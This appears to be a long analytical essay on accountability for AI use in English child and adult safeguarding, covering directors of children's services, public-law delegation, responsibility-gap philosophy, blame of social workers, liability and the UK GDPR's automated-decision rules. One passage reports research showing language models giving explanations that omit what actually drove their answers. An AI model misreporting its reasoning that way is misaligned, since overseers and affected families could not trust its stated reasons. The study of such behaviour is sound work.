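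Parliament then created a single post in each council responsible for both education and children's social care. Section 18 of the Children Act 2004 requires every English council with children's services to appoint a director of children's services, and section 19 requires it to designate a councillor as lead member. Under government guidance, the director is professionally responsible for the services and the lead member is politically responsible. The director cannot read every referral, and the Act does not require it. But a director who does not know that supervisors are closing referrals unread is in the same position as the managers Laming criticised.

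Sharon Shoesmith was the director in Haringey when Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old boy known in the press as Baby P, died there in August 2007. He had been subject to a child protection plan. After the criminal trial in November 2008, the Secretary of State, Ed Balls, ordered an urgent inspection by Ofsted and other inspectorates. Their report was damning, and on 1 December Balls announced at a press conference that he was directing Haringey to replace her. A week later the council dismissed her without notice or compensation.

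In R (Shoesmith) v Ofsted (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the Secretary of State and Haringey had both acted unlawfully because neither had given Shoesmith a fair chance to answer the criticisms before removing her. She lost her claim against Ofsted. The Secretary of State's side relied on a director's accountability for the whole service, but Lord Justice Maurice Kay replied that "accountability" is "not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'". He also made clear that the court was not finding her blameless.

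The judgment distinguishes accountability from automatic dismissal. The director had to explain what her department had done, including work she had never seen, and she could in principle lose her job over it. But she was first entitled to know the case against her and respond to it. This right also makes accountability more useful, because an official who knows she will be dismissed after a death, whatever she says, has little reason to explain candidly what happened.

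### Sign-off in Pennsylvania

Laming wanted supervisors to sign files, and similar requirements are law in some American systems. Pennsylvania's state rules require a supervisor at the county agency to regularly review every child abuse report under investigation and to log those reviews at least every ten calendar days. If the caseworker finds substantial evidence of abuse, the report becomes "indicated", which can put the alleged abuser's name on a state register. State law requires the head of the county agency, or someone they designate, to approve that finding, and a lawyer for the agency to review it.

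These rules leave dated evidence that someone other than the caseworker was responsible for each stage, and they give the accused person some protection from a careless finding. Senior approval is not required for a finding that a report is "unfounded", though the supervisor's log covers both outcomes. A supervisor who reads only the caseworker's notes can check whether the conclusion follows from them but cannot check whether the caseworker left something out, and may come to make the ten-day entries out of habit. Laming's recommendation listed reading and reviewing separately from signing, and only the signature is easy to verify afterwards.

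### Delegation and fettered discretion

Under English public law, when Parliament gives a power to a particular body, only that body may exercise it, unless the legislation expressly or implicitly allows someone else to do so. In Barnard v National Dock Labour Board (1953), a local board had the power to discipline dockers, but a port manager had suspended some of them. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were invalid. The board could not make them valid by approving them later, because a body with no power to delegate a decision cannot adopt one that somebody else has already made.

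Government departments can function despite this rule because of Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943). During the war, an official in the Ministry of Works signed an order requisitioning a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter personally. Lord Greene held that ministers have too many functions to perform them all themselves, so a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for giving the work to anyone too junior to do it competently. The principle is relevant to safeguarding when a senior official bans a teacher from the classroom on behalf of the Secretary of State for Education. It does not apply where Parliament intended the minister to decide personally. In R v Adams (2020), the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican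 politician, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the minister had not personally considered his detention order as Parliament intended.

Councils delegate mainly under statutory powers that refer to committees, councillors, officers and certain outside bodies, but not to software. Section 47 allows a council to "cause" enquiries "to be made", so others can gather information for it. There is no obvious reason why they should not use software to search records or draft a chronology. But the section leaves the council to decide which enquiries are necessary and whether to act.

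The rule against fettering discretion lets a public body adopt a policy, but the people authorised to decide must not apply it so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1971), a ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25, which excluded gas cylinders on which the company had spent more than £4 million. The House of Lords accepted the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Similarly, a council can have a policy of closing anonymous referrals that contain no detail, provided staff will consider reasons to depart from it.

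A decision-maker can also go wrong by deferring to someone else. In Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract gravel from certain farmland if the agriculture minister objected. He signed the refusal himself, but the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A supervisor who closed every referral that a model rated "low" would be in much the same position, because she would be closing referrals in her own name without exercising the judgement the council had authorised her to exercise.

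### When software produces the answer

Suppose a council lets an AI agent close referrals without anyone looking at them. A parent or school challenging a closure could argue that no statute allowed the council to delegate the decision to software. The council might reply that the software is only a tool, and that its officers made the decision when they chose the rules and switched it on. This reply has some force, since a council doesn't delegate its powers by using a calculator. But it leads to the fettering problem, because officers who decided in advance how to treat every future referral could not have considered what was unusual about this one. The council would be in a stronger position if a person could see each case and override the software, and did so when the facts required it.

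Parliament has sometimes authorised computers to make decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions that would otherwise fall to an official, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. Section 47 of the Children Act and section 42 of the Care Act contain no such permission. This suggests that a council needs such permission before it lets a computer decide, but Parliament may have legislated for benefits only out of caution. Someone could also argue that Carltona should extend to software, since ministers cannot do everything themselves and can answer for a machine as they do for an official. However, Lord Greene was describing responsible officials, who can explain their reasons and refuse a bad instruction.

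No English court appears to have decided whether a council may use software to make a safeguarding decision, or how much attention a person must give to the software's output before the decision counts as theirs. Data protection law has separate rules on automated decisions, but complying with them would not give a council a power it otherwise lacked.

The closest ruling abroad is probably Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), from Australia's Federal Court. A tax official entered information into a system that generated a letter telling Mr Pintarich he could settle his debt with a lump sum, which he paid. The tax office later said it had never agreed to cancel the remaining interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision required someone to have reached a conclusion by a mental process, and that nobody had. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing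 that the law's idea of a decision had to adapt to automation and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

The ruling does not bind English courts, and it concerned a different statute. But it resembles the Haringey judgment, where a letter announced a section 47 decision that the court held nobody had made. If an English court followed the Australian majority, an automatic letter telling a school that its referral was closed might not record any decision, in which case the council would still have to decide what to do about the child.

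## Why a person must answer, and how blame can be misplaced

Parliament could let software close safeguarding referrals, just as it has let computers decide some benefit claims. Whether it should do so depends on what people gain when someone must answer for a decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relationship with another party who can ask questions and pass judgement. In safeguarding, that party could be a parent, a court or a regulator.

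### What an accountable person does

Suppose the council closes the referral about the boy with the bruised arm, and his grandmother rings to ask why. The supervisor can tell her that the man who gripped his arm has moved out. The grandmother can reply that he moved back in on Sunday.

A language model could also write the grandmother a clear explanation, but that explanation might not describe what produced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People misreport their reasons too, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977, so a human explanation can also be wrong. But the supervisor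 has to defend her explanation under questioning, and a colleague can hold her to the same reasoning in the next case. Even if a council gives its reasons in a letter, it still needs someone who knows the case well enough to discuss it.

The supervisor can also reopen the referral, and without that power her explanation would be of little use. A software agent might recognise why the man's return matters and reopen the case on a Sunday night, when the office is shut. Someone would still need authority over the agent in case it missed this, and the grandmother would need a way to reach that person.

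Sanctions are harder to apply to software, which has no career or reputation to protect. Its owner can withdraw or correct it after a mistake, which protects later families, but that prospect will not make it more careful beforehand. Organisations do respond to sanctions. Ofsted can rate a council's children's services inadequate, and ministers can take them out of the council's control. But a fine comes out of the budget that pays for social workers. Parliament has also ruled out the gravest sanction, a conviction for corporate manslaughter, when a council fails a child in a section 47 enquiry (Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, section 7).

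Councils are much better placed than individuals to repair harm. They have money, and they can correct their own files and tell the GP and the school that an allegation was unfounded. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about councils, can recommend an apology and a payment without finding any individual at fault. An apology may mean more from the official who made the mistake, and under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. Text generated by software is only an apology if an official adopts it.

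Accountability also helps to justify coercion. A social worker who insists on seeing a seven-year-old boy alone and a judge who removes him from home are both using the power of the state. Most of their authority comes from institutions, since Parliament made the law and the social worker has no personal right to question the boy. A parent facing this power has a claim to a hearing from someone they might persuade, even though a parent could reasonably care more about accuracy and prefer software that made fewer mistakes. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions can lose legitimacy when people cannot understand or take part in how officials reach them, even if the results are good. His argument applies equally to an official who signs whatever the software produces.

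An organisation can meet many of the demands of accountability, particularly repairing harm. It needs a person mainly to answer questions and reconsider the decision, so that person should be whoever could have decided differently, even if someone else's name is on the case note.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

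1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. Neither of them is then responsible for that behaviour.
4. Nobody else is in a better position, so nobody is responsible.

A statistical model used in safeguarding might rate a boy's family as low risk because of a pattern in past cases that no programmer chose and no supervisor could see.

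Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that war can be just only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes. He considered and rejected three candidates: the programmers, who may have warned of the weapon's limits and cannot foresee its choices; the commanding officer, who does not control which target it picks; and the machine, which cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Someone who thinks the state may coerce families only if an official answers for it could reason in the same way about child protection. The argument would then apply to an AI agent that closes or escalates referrals alone, and much less to a risk score that a supervisor considers with other evidence.

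Matthias's argument requires too much foresight before anyone can be held responsible. The owner of a dog that has bitten before cannot predict the next bite, but is still responsible for letting it loose in a playground. Similarly, a council can know that a model will sometimes miss serious harm without knowing which child it will miss. A council that uses the model anyway, with no check, is responsible for taking that risk. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ordinary ways people hold each other responsible are varied enough to cope with AI. A gap may remain where no careful council or supplier would have expected the error, but unforeseeable accidents also happened before AI.

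In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps would occur or shown why they would be bad. Königs finds neither the worry about harmful consequences nor the worry about the rules of war convincing. The law can, for example, make a supplier or council pay for harm whether or not anyone was to blame, which compensates victims and gives buyers a reason to choose safer tools.

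That is a good answer about money, but it does not help the grandmother, who wants someone to reconsider the case while the boy is still at home. Nobody has to be at fault for that to happen. Before the council switches the software on, it can give a particular supervisor the job of answering for decisions made with it, and the supervisor will have that job even if the error turns out to be nobody's fault.

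Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps might be welcome. Some decisions wrong somebody whatever the official does, and being responsible for them is a psychological and social burden. Many child protection decisions are like this, such as whether to leave a girl with a loving mother who neglects her. Handing such a choice to a machine might spare the social worker some anguish, but the mother and daughter must live with the result, and the mother would have nobody to argue with.

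### Many hands

Organisations had trouble identifying who was responsible long before they used AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility. One places it on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, although that person may have had little influence on what happened. The other places it on the whole group, which treats a clerk who objected like the manager who ignored her. He proposed asking, for each official, whether their act or failure to act contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. An official cannot escape responsibility by showing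 that a colleague would have done the same thing. Finding one person responsible also doesn't reduce anyone else's share, so a social worker who never visited and a manager who never asked can both be fully responsible.

When AI is used, more people can contribute to an error. Magic Notes, a transcription tool for social workers, comes from the company Beam and uses AI from Deepgram and OpenAI (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025). If a note contains an invented sentence, those three companies, the council officers who bought the tool, the manager who introduced it and the social worker who saved the note have all contributed. In *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, a literature review for the regulator Social Work England, Haider and colleagues list responsibility for decisions made by AI among the legal and regulatory concerns, but they had little direct evidence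 because 95% of the peer-reviewed articles they found came from health disciplines.

Thompson's questions work reasonably well here. The social worker was at the visit and could have noticed that the sentence was false. The officer who bought the tool could have tested it on recordings of people with strong local accents. The companies could have measured how often the tool invents things. Each had a different opportunity to prevent the error, so it makes sense to assign each a different duty in advance.

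### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the last person to operate an automated system often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had limited control.

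One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the control panel had misled them.

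An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She failed at her job, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. A person can therefore be at fault and still be a crumple zone, absorbing blame that belongs partly to others.

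Social workers could easily end up in the same position. Eichler (2026) reports researchers' warning that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk from errors in AI-generated content. Smith and Ives (2026), in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, describe a workshop where participants feared that employers would use the time AI saves to have staff see more people, leaving too little time to check its output. One manager interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wanted to test whether social workers using AI could make two home visits a day instead of one.

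An invented example shows how the time a manager allows for checking affects the number of errors. Ten social workers each save four AI-drafted notes a day, or 8,000 over 200 working days. One draft in 50 contains a serious error, which makes 160. Suppose a careful check takes 15 minutes and catches 95% of these errors, leaving eight, while a hurried check takes five minutes and catches 80%, leaving 32. If the manager allows only five minutes, 24 more errors reach the files each year. If one of the 32 leads to harm, the social worker who saved that note did miss an error, but disciplining her would leave the other 31 in the files.

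The objection to naming one person is therefore serious, but removing the social worker's duty would be a mistake. If a note wrongly records that a woman talked about suicide, the supplier has no way of knowing, but the social worker who sat with her does. So the social worker should answer for comparing the draft with what she saw and heard, her manager for whether she had time to do so, and the supplier for how often the drafts are wrong. In the example, halving the supplier's error rate would remove 16 of the 32 remaining errors without taking any staff time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and for many kinds of error that will be the supplier.

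### Fear of blame

Naming a person can also make decisions worse. Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy, reviewed child protection in England for the government and published her final report in May 2011. She found that decades of reforms, many of them responses to a child's death, had made the system too focused on procedure. Each new rule had seemed sensible, but together the rules left social workers less time with children and less room for judgement. Staff could protect themselves by showing that they had followed the process, whether or not it had helped the child. Munro wanted fewer central rules, and she wanted reviewers to ask why an action had made sense to the people involved.

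People often cite the aftermath of Peter Connelly's death as an example of defensive practice. Councils made about 6,500 applications for care orders in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 in the following year, according to Cafcass, the body that represents children in the family courts. The timing suggests that publicity affected decisions, but it does not show that the extra applications were wrong. The guardians who represented these children largely supported the councils' decisions to apply when Cafcass asked them. Fear may have led some councils to intervene unnecessarily and others to act on cases they had neglected.

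Blame can lead to prosecution. After eight-year-old Gabriel Fernandez died in Los Angeles County in 2013, prosecutors charged two social workers and two supervisors with child abuse and falsifying records. A California appeal court ordered the charges dismissed in 2020. Smith and Ives find that clinicians in the UK risk being held responsible, even criminally, for harm that results from following an incorrect AI output, because they chose to follow it. They argue that this could be unfair when a developer built the tool to influence clinical decisions or an employer told the clinician to use it.

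If social workers expect to take the blame for AI errors, some will use the tools secretly and others will refuse tools that would help. A worker who finds a false sentence in an earlier note may also keep quiet, and then nobody will know to check other files for the same fault.

One answer is to separate having to explain a mistake from being punished for it. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason discussed a "substitution test" of whether a comparable, competent colleague might have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual is likely to achieve little, and the organisation should change the circumstances. A social worker who skims her ninth draft of the day because her manager has doubled her visits would probably pass this test, but one who saves a draft unread on a quiet afternoon, after training,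 probably would not. Both should have to explain what happened. If a whole team shares a bad habit, every member could pass the test, so the employer also has to ask who allowed the habit to form.

### Discipline over unchecked notes

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the profession's membership body, tells social workers in *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you". It adds that if something goes wrong, their liability is greater if they used AI on a private device, or on a work device without their employer's permission. BASW also asks employers to provide training, evaluate the tools continuously and appoint a senior practice lead for the ethical use of AI. It tells staff that employers should not expect them to use AI without training and clear guidance.

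Luke Geoghegan, the association's head of policy, said in Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* that when time is short, it is "too easy to accept the answer given rather than question it". He wanted scrutiny to match the task, so a recommendation drawn from an assessment would need more checking than the minutes of a routine meeting.

In February 2026, Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for mistakes in AI-generated notes. The institute's researchers thought that employers and policymakers were not fully mitigating the risks. Unconfirmed reports relayed through BASW describe employers disciplining staff who had not checked their AI-drafted notes. The reports lack details of the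 cases, so it is unclear how common this is or whether the staff had been trained.

*Sanctions Frameworks for AI-Related Misconduct* (Baggs, 2026) describes how the courts have dealt publicly with similar failures by lawyers. In Ayinde v Haringey (2025), a pupil barrister, still in training, had put fake citations before the court. She denied using AI but gave no coherent explanation, and the court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. In a case heard alongside it, a solicitor apologised for relying on legal research that his client had done with AI. In May 2026, a judge publicly admonished the law firm Pinsent Masons after it sent the court a letter with invented statutory references, then answered the court's query with another AI-drafted letter.

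The judges in Ayinde decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the case raised questions about the people who had trained and supervised the pupil barrister and given her work. They also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. Employers of social workers could likewise look beyond the individual. The comparison has limits, because anyone can look up a citation, whereas the only evidence of what a mother said in her kitchen may be a recording and the social worker's memory.

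### What regulators expect

Professional regulators have generally begun by applying their existing standards to AI. Pharmacy.biz, a trade news site, reports that Great Britain's pharmacy regulator holds professionals personally accountable for decisions they make using AI, but also expects pharmacy owners to meet its standards. Islington Council's procedure for adult social care similarly applies Social Work England's standard on accountable practice to staff who use AI.

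The Ontario College of Social Workers and Social Service Workers (OCSWSSW), the province's regulator, goes further. Its *Practice Notes* (2026) describes identifying and addressing the risks of a technology as the registrant's "sole responsibility". That may be reasonable for a practitioner in private practice who picks her own software. But a council social worker usually cannot choose the tool, see the supplier's test results or find out that the underlying model has changed, so she cannot identify and address all the risks alone.

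Social Work England has yet to settle on detailed rules. Its *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) reports a roundtable held in May with social work leaders, academics and people who had used services. Participants wanted AI to have no role in decisions about a person's care, and thought regulation should make this explicit. Their views are not the regulator's policy. Taken literally, they would rule out a risk score that a supervisor merely considers.

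The roundtable also debated whether prescriptive guidance might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. It need not, since drivers are responsible for their driving even though the Highway Code tells them what safe driving involves. A social worker can also defend herself better if she knows what a proper check consists of. Participants raised a stronger objection, that detailed guidance quickly goes out of date, and some preferred broad principles for that reason.

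Those principles may come from a wider group. On 17 September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health and care professionals, published its *Joint Statement of Intent* (2026) with ten regulators and an alliance representing 28 accredited registers. The statement sets out plans for shared principles on the safe, effective and ethical use of AI. ICT&health's *UK health regulators unite on professional use of AI* (2026) reports that the signatories include the regulators of doctors, nurses and social workers, and that the signatories want to avoid different expectations for each profession. The authority names overreliance and the erosion of professional judgement among the risks. The signatories had not yet written the principles, so the statement did not change what a social worker must do.

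A week earlier, a national commission on AI in healthcare had called for more clarity about professionals' responsibilities, according to Bone's *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (2026). *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October. Because the commission covered healthcare, its recommendations may not apply to a council's child protection team.

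*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published by the Department for Education on 20 November 2026, is non-statutory national guidance for children's and adults' social care in England. In the accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the chief social worker for children, Isabelle Trowler, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. She stated the employer's share of responsibility more clearly than most of the regulators have.

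The regulators focus on individuals partly because of the powers they have. Social Work England can remove a social worker from the register, but it cannot sanction the council that gave her five minutes to check a note. Ofsted and the Care Quality Commission inspect councils, but no regulator approves transcription tools for social work before councils buy them. An investigation into a complaint about a social worker will therefore tend to produce a finding about her, unless someone refers the wider problem elsewhere.

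### Who pays for an error

The employer usually pays the compensation. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, it must pay for a legal wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Courts look for a close connection between the wrong and the work. In WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants (2020), an auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

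A social worker who uses a banned app on her phone to write up a visit is in a different position, because she is still trying to do the council's work. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus company had to pay for a crash its driver caused by obstructing a rival bus, even though it had forbidden drivers to do this. A court might well hold the council liable for the use of a banned app in the same way. BASW's warning about increased liability is therefore more useful as a warning about discipline and registration than about damages. An employer can in theory recover its losses from the careless employee, as the House of Lords confirmed in Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage (1957), but employers and their insurers rarely try.

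A family cannot rely on vicarious liability if the social worker committed no legal wrong, and the Supreme Court's rulings in the Poole and Surrey cases make negligence difficult to establish. The family may have a better chance with a claim against the council itself, under the Human Rights Act or under data protection law, which makes the council responsible for the accuracy of the personal data it holds. A supplier that only processes data on the council's instructions is liable under that law if it breaches a processor's duties or departs from those instructions.

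Whether the council can recover its money from the supplier depends mostly on the contract. Software suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of AI output, require the customer to check it and cap their total liability, often based on the annual fee. If a council pays £60,000 a year for a transcription tool and a false note leads to a £200,000 settlement, a cap of one year's fees would leave the council bearing at least £140,000. It would probably bear the whole sum if the contract made it responsible for checking the output. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence and requires many other exclusions to be reasonable. In judging reasonableness, however, a court may think a council with its own lawyers could have negotiated better terms.

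Product liability law currently offers little help in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving fault, but it probably does not cover software supplied online. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it would often not cover a parent distressed by a needless enquiry.

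A council has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can ask for measured error rates, notice before the underlying model changes, help with investigations and a higher liability cap for errors the supplier could have prevented. Without terms like these, the supplier has little financial reason to reduce the errors that social workers must catch.

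## Legal limits on automated decisions

The main English rules on decisions that software makes about people are in data protection law. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the amended British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Its rules on automated decisions apply to credit agencies and employers as well as councils, and they fit some parts of safeguarding badly.

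### From a ban to a permission

Until February 2026, Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that had legal effects for them or affected them about as seriously. An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, the person had explicitly consented, or the law authorised it and set suitable safeguards.

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA), *Automated decision-making*, replaced Article 22 with four new articles:

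- Article 22A defines the key terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is significant if it has a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one.
- Article 22B restricts significant, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.
- Article 22C requires safeguards whenever an organisation makes a significant decision by solely automated means.
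- Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

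Police forces follow parallel rules when they process data for law enforcement. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018, a decision is significant only if its effect on the person is adverse. If police software wrongly rated a report of domestic abuse as low risk, the victim could argue that losing protection was an adverse effect, but the force might reply that she was no worse off than before she rang.

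The regulator's guidance on the new articles is still a draft, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published on 31 March 2026 as *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO kept the older version available until it could finish the new one. On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), though its publications still use the old initials. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the regulator to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, 2026). In mid-November it still listed its guidance on both subjects as forthcoming.

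### Which decisions are significant

ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), defines "decision" broadly as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a simple rule that a person has set does not make a decision of its own. A program that redirects referrals about children who live in another council's area is therefore probably outside the rules on automated decisions, but one that estimates how likely a child is to suffer harm, and closes the referral if the estimate is low, is making a decision.

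A council would have a weak argument if it claimed that closing a referral has no significant effect because the child is left where he was. The ICO counts access to essential public services among the effects to consider, and warns that a decision with little impact on most people can significantly affect people at risk, such as children. The boy with the bruised arm loses the chance that a social worker will investigate his injury. Where an organisation cannot reliably tell which people its decisions will seriously affect, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to all of them. A council that closes referrals by score would nearly always be in that position.

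Putting people in a queue can also count as an automated decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) includes the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement. Software that ranks referrals could fall under the same rules if the lowest-ranked referrals wait for days, even though a person eventually reads them all.

The ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to have a significant effect in most cases. This puts most transcription tools outside the articles on automated decisions. A false sentence in a child protection file can have grave consequences, but usually through a decision that somebody else makes.

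### What makes human involvement meaningful

The ICO expects the person to review the decision while the outcome can still be changed, and to have the authority to change it. They should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data behind the decision. The organisation should record what the person did.

These criteria apply to each decision about a person. If software closes 4,000 referrals a year and a supervisor checks one in 20, the other 3,800 closures are solely automated. Someone must also review the decision before it takes effect. The manager who chose the cut-off score and the administrator who typed in the referral do not count as involved in each closure.

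Article 22A also requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health or behaviour. Risk scores are a form of profiling. The ICO is concerned that a reviewer may find a profile hard to explain or challenge, making it easier to approve the result without properly assessing it.

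Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are automated. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the software was often making them. A council that calls its model "decision support" could be making the same mistake.

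### Sensitive data

Nearly every referral contains what the UK GDPR calls special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sex life. A description of a bruise is probably health data, and so is a note that a mother has depression. The stricter rule applies even if the software uses only a small amount of such data, according to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026). It can also cover inferences. If a council uses a model to infer that a father is mentally ill, it has processed special category data even if the inference is wrong.

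Article 22B allows a solely automated significant decision using this data on one of three grounds. Explicit consent is rarely realistic when a parent may be the person causing harm, and a child protection referral does not involve a contract. The remaining ground is that the law requires or authorises the decision, and the council must then also show a substantial public interest. The Data Protection Act has a suitable condition for safeguarding children and adults at risk, which can apply when asking for consent would undermine the protection.

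The ICO interprets "authorised by law" broadly. No statute has to mention automation if the organisation has a legal power to do the task and automating the decision is the most reasonable and proportionate way to do it. A council would struggle to show that letting software close referrals unread meets the second condition if a supervisor could read each one in ten minutes. Even if the council satisfied the ICO, it might still lack the power in public law to leave the decision to software.

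Article 22B also prevents charities and private care providers from relying on "recognised legitimate interest" for a solely automated significant decision. The 2025 Act created this legal basis for certain purposes, including safeguarding, and it does not require the organisation to weigh its interests against the person's. A charity could use it to justify telling the council about an older man's injuries, but not to justify letting software decide by itself whether to stop his support.

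### Safeguards after the decision

When an organisation makes a significant decision by solely automated means, Article 22C requires it to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A general privacy notice does not meet the duty to tell the person. According to ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation should explain how it reached the particular decision, including which factors contributed.

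Human intervention is a review that the person asks for after a decision takes effect. The human involvement that Article 22A refers to comes before then, and can take the decision outside the rules. The reviewer needs the original facts as well as anything new the person provides. The organisation must respond within a month, but can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

These safeguards suit someone refused a loan, who knows about the refusal and has every reason to object. A seven-year-old may not know that anyone made a referral about him. His mother can usually exercise his rights for him, but she may be the person hurting him, or be relieved that the council is no longer involved. The teaching assistant who reported the bruise is the most likely to object, but Article 22C gives her no rights because the decision is not about her. She would have to go through the school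 and the local escalation procedure. A month is also a long time compared with the one working day a council has to decide how to respond to a referral.

Telling people about a decision can put a child at risk. If software escalated the boy's case and the council promptly explained this to his mother's partner, the partner could pressure the boy before a social worker arrived. The council would need a legal exemption to delay or withhold that information.

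### Two judgments from the EU's highest court

The EU has kept a version of Article 22 much like the one Britain replaced, and its Court of Justice has interpreted it strictly. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose how it weighted the facts it used. It argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions.

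The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

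A child protection agency that buys risk scores from a company and nearly always follows them seems to be in much the same position as the lender. If the agency runs the model itself, the explanation is less likely to get lost between two organisations, but the point about heavy reliance still applies. An official's signature would not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

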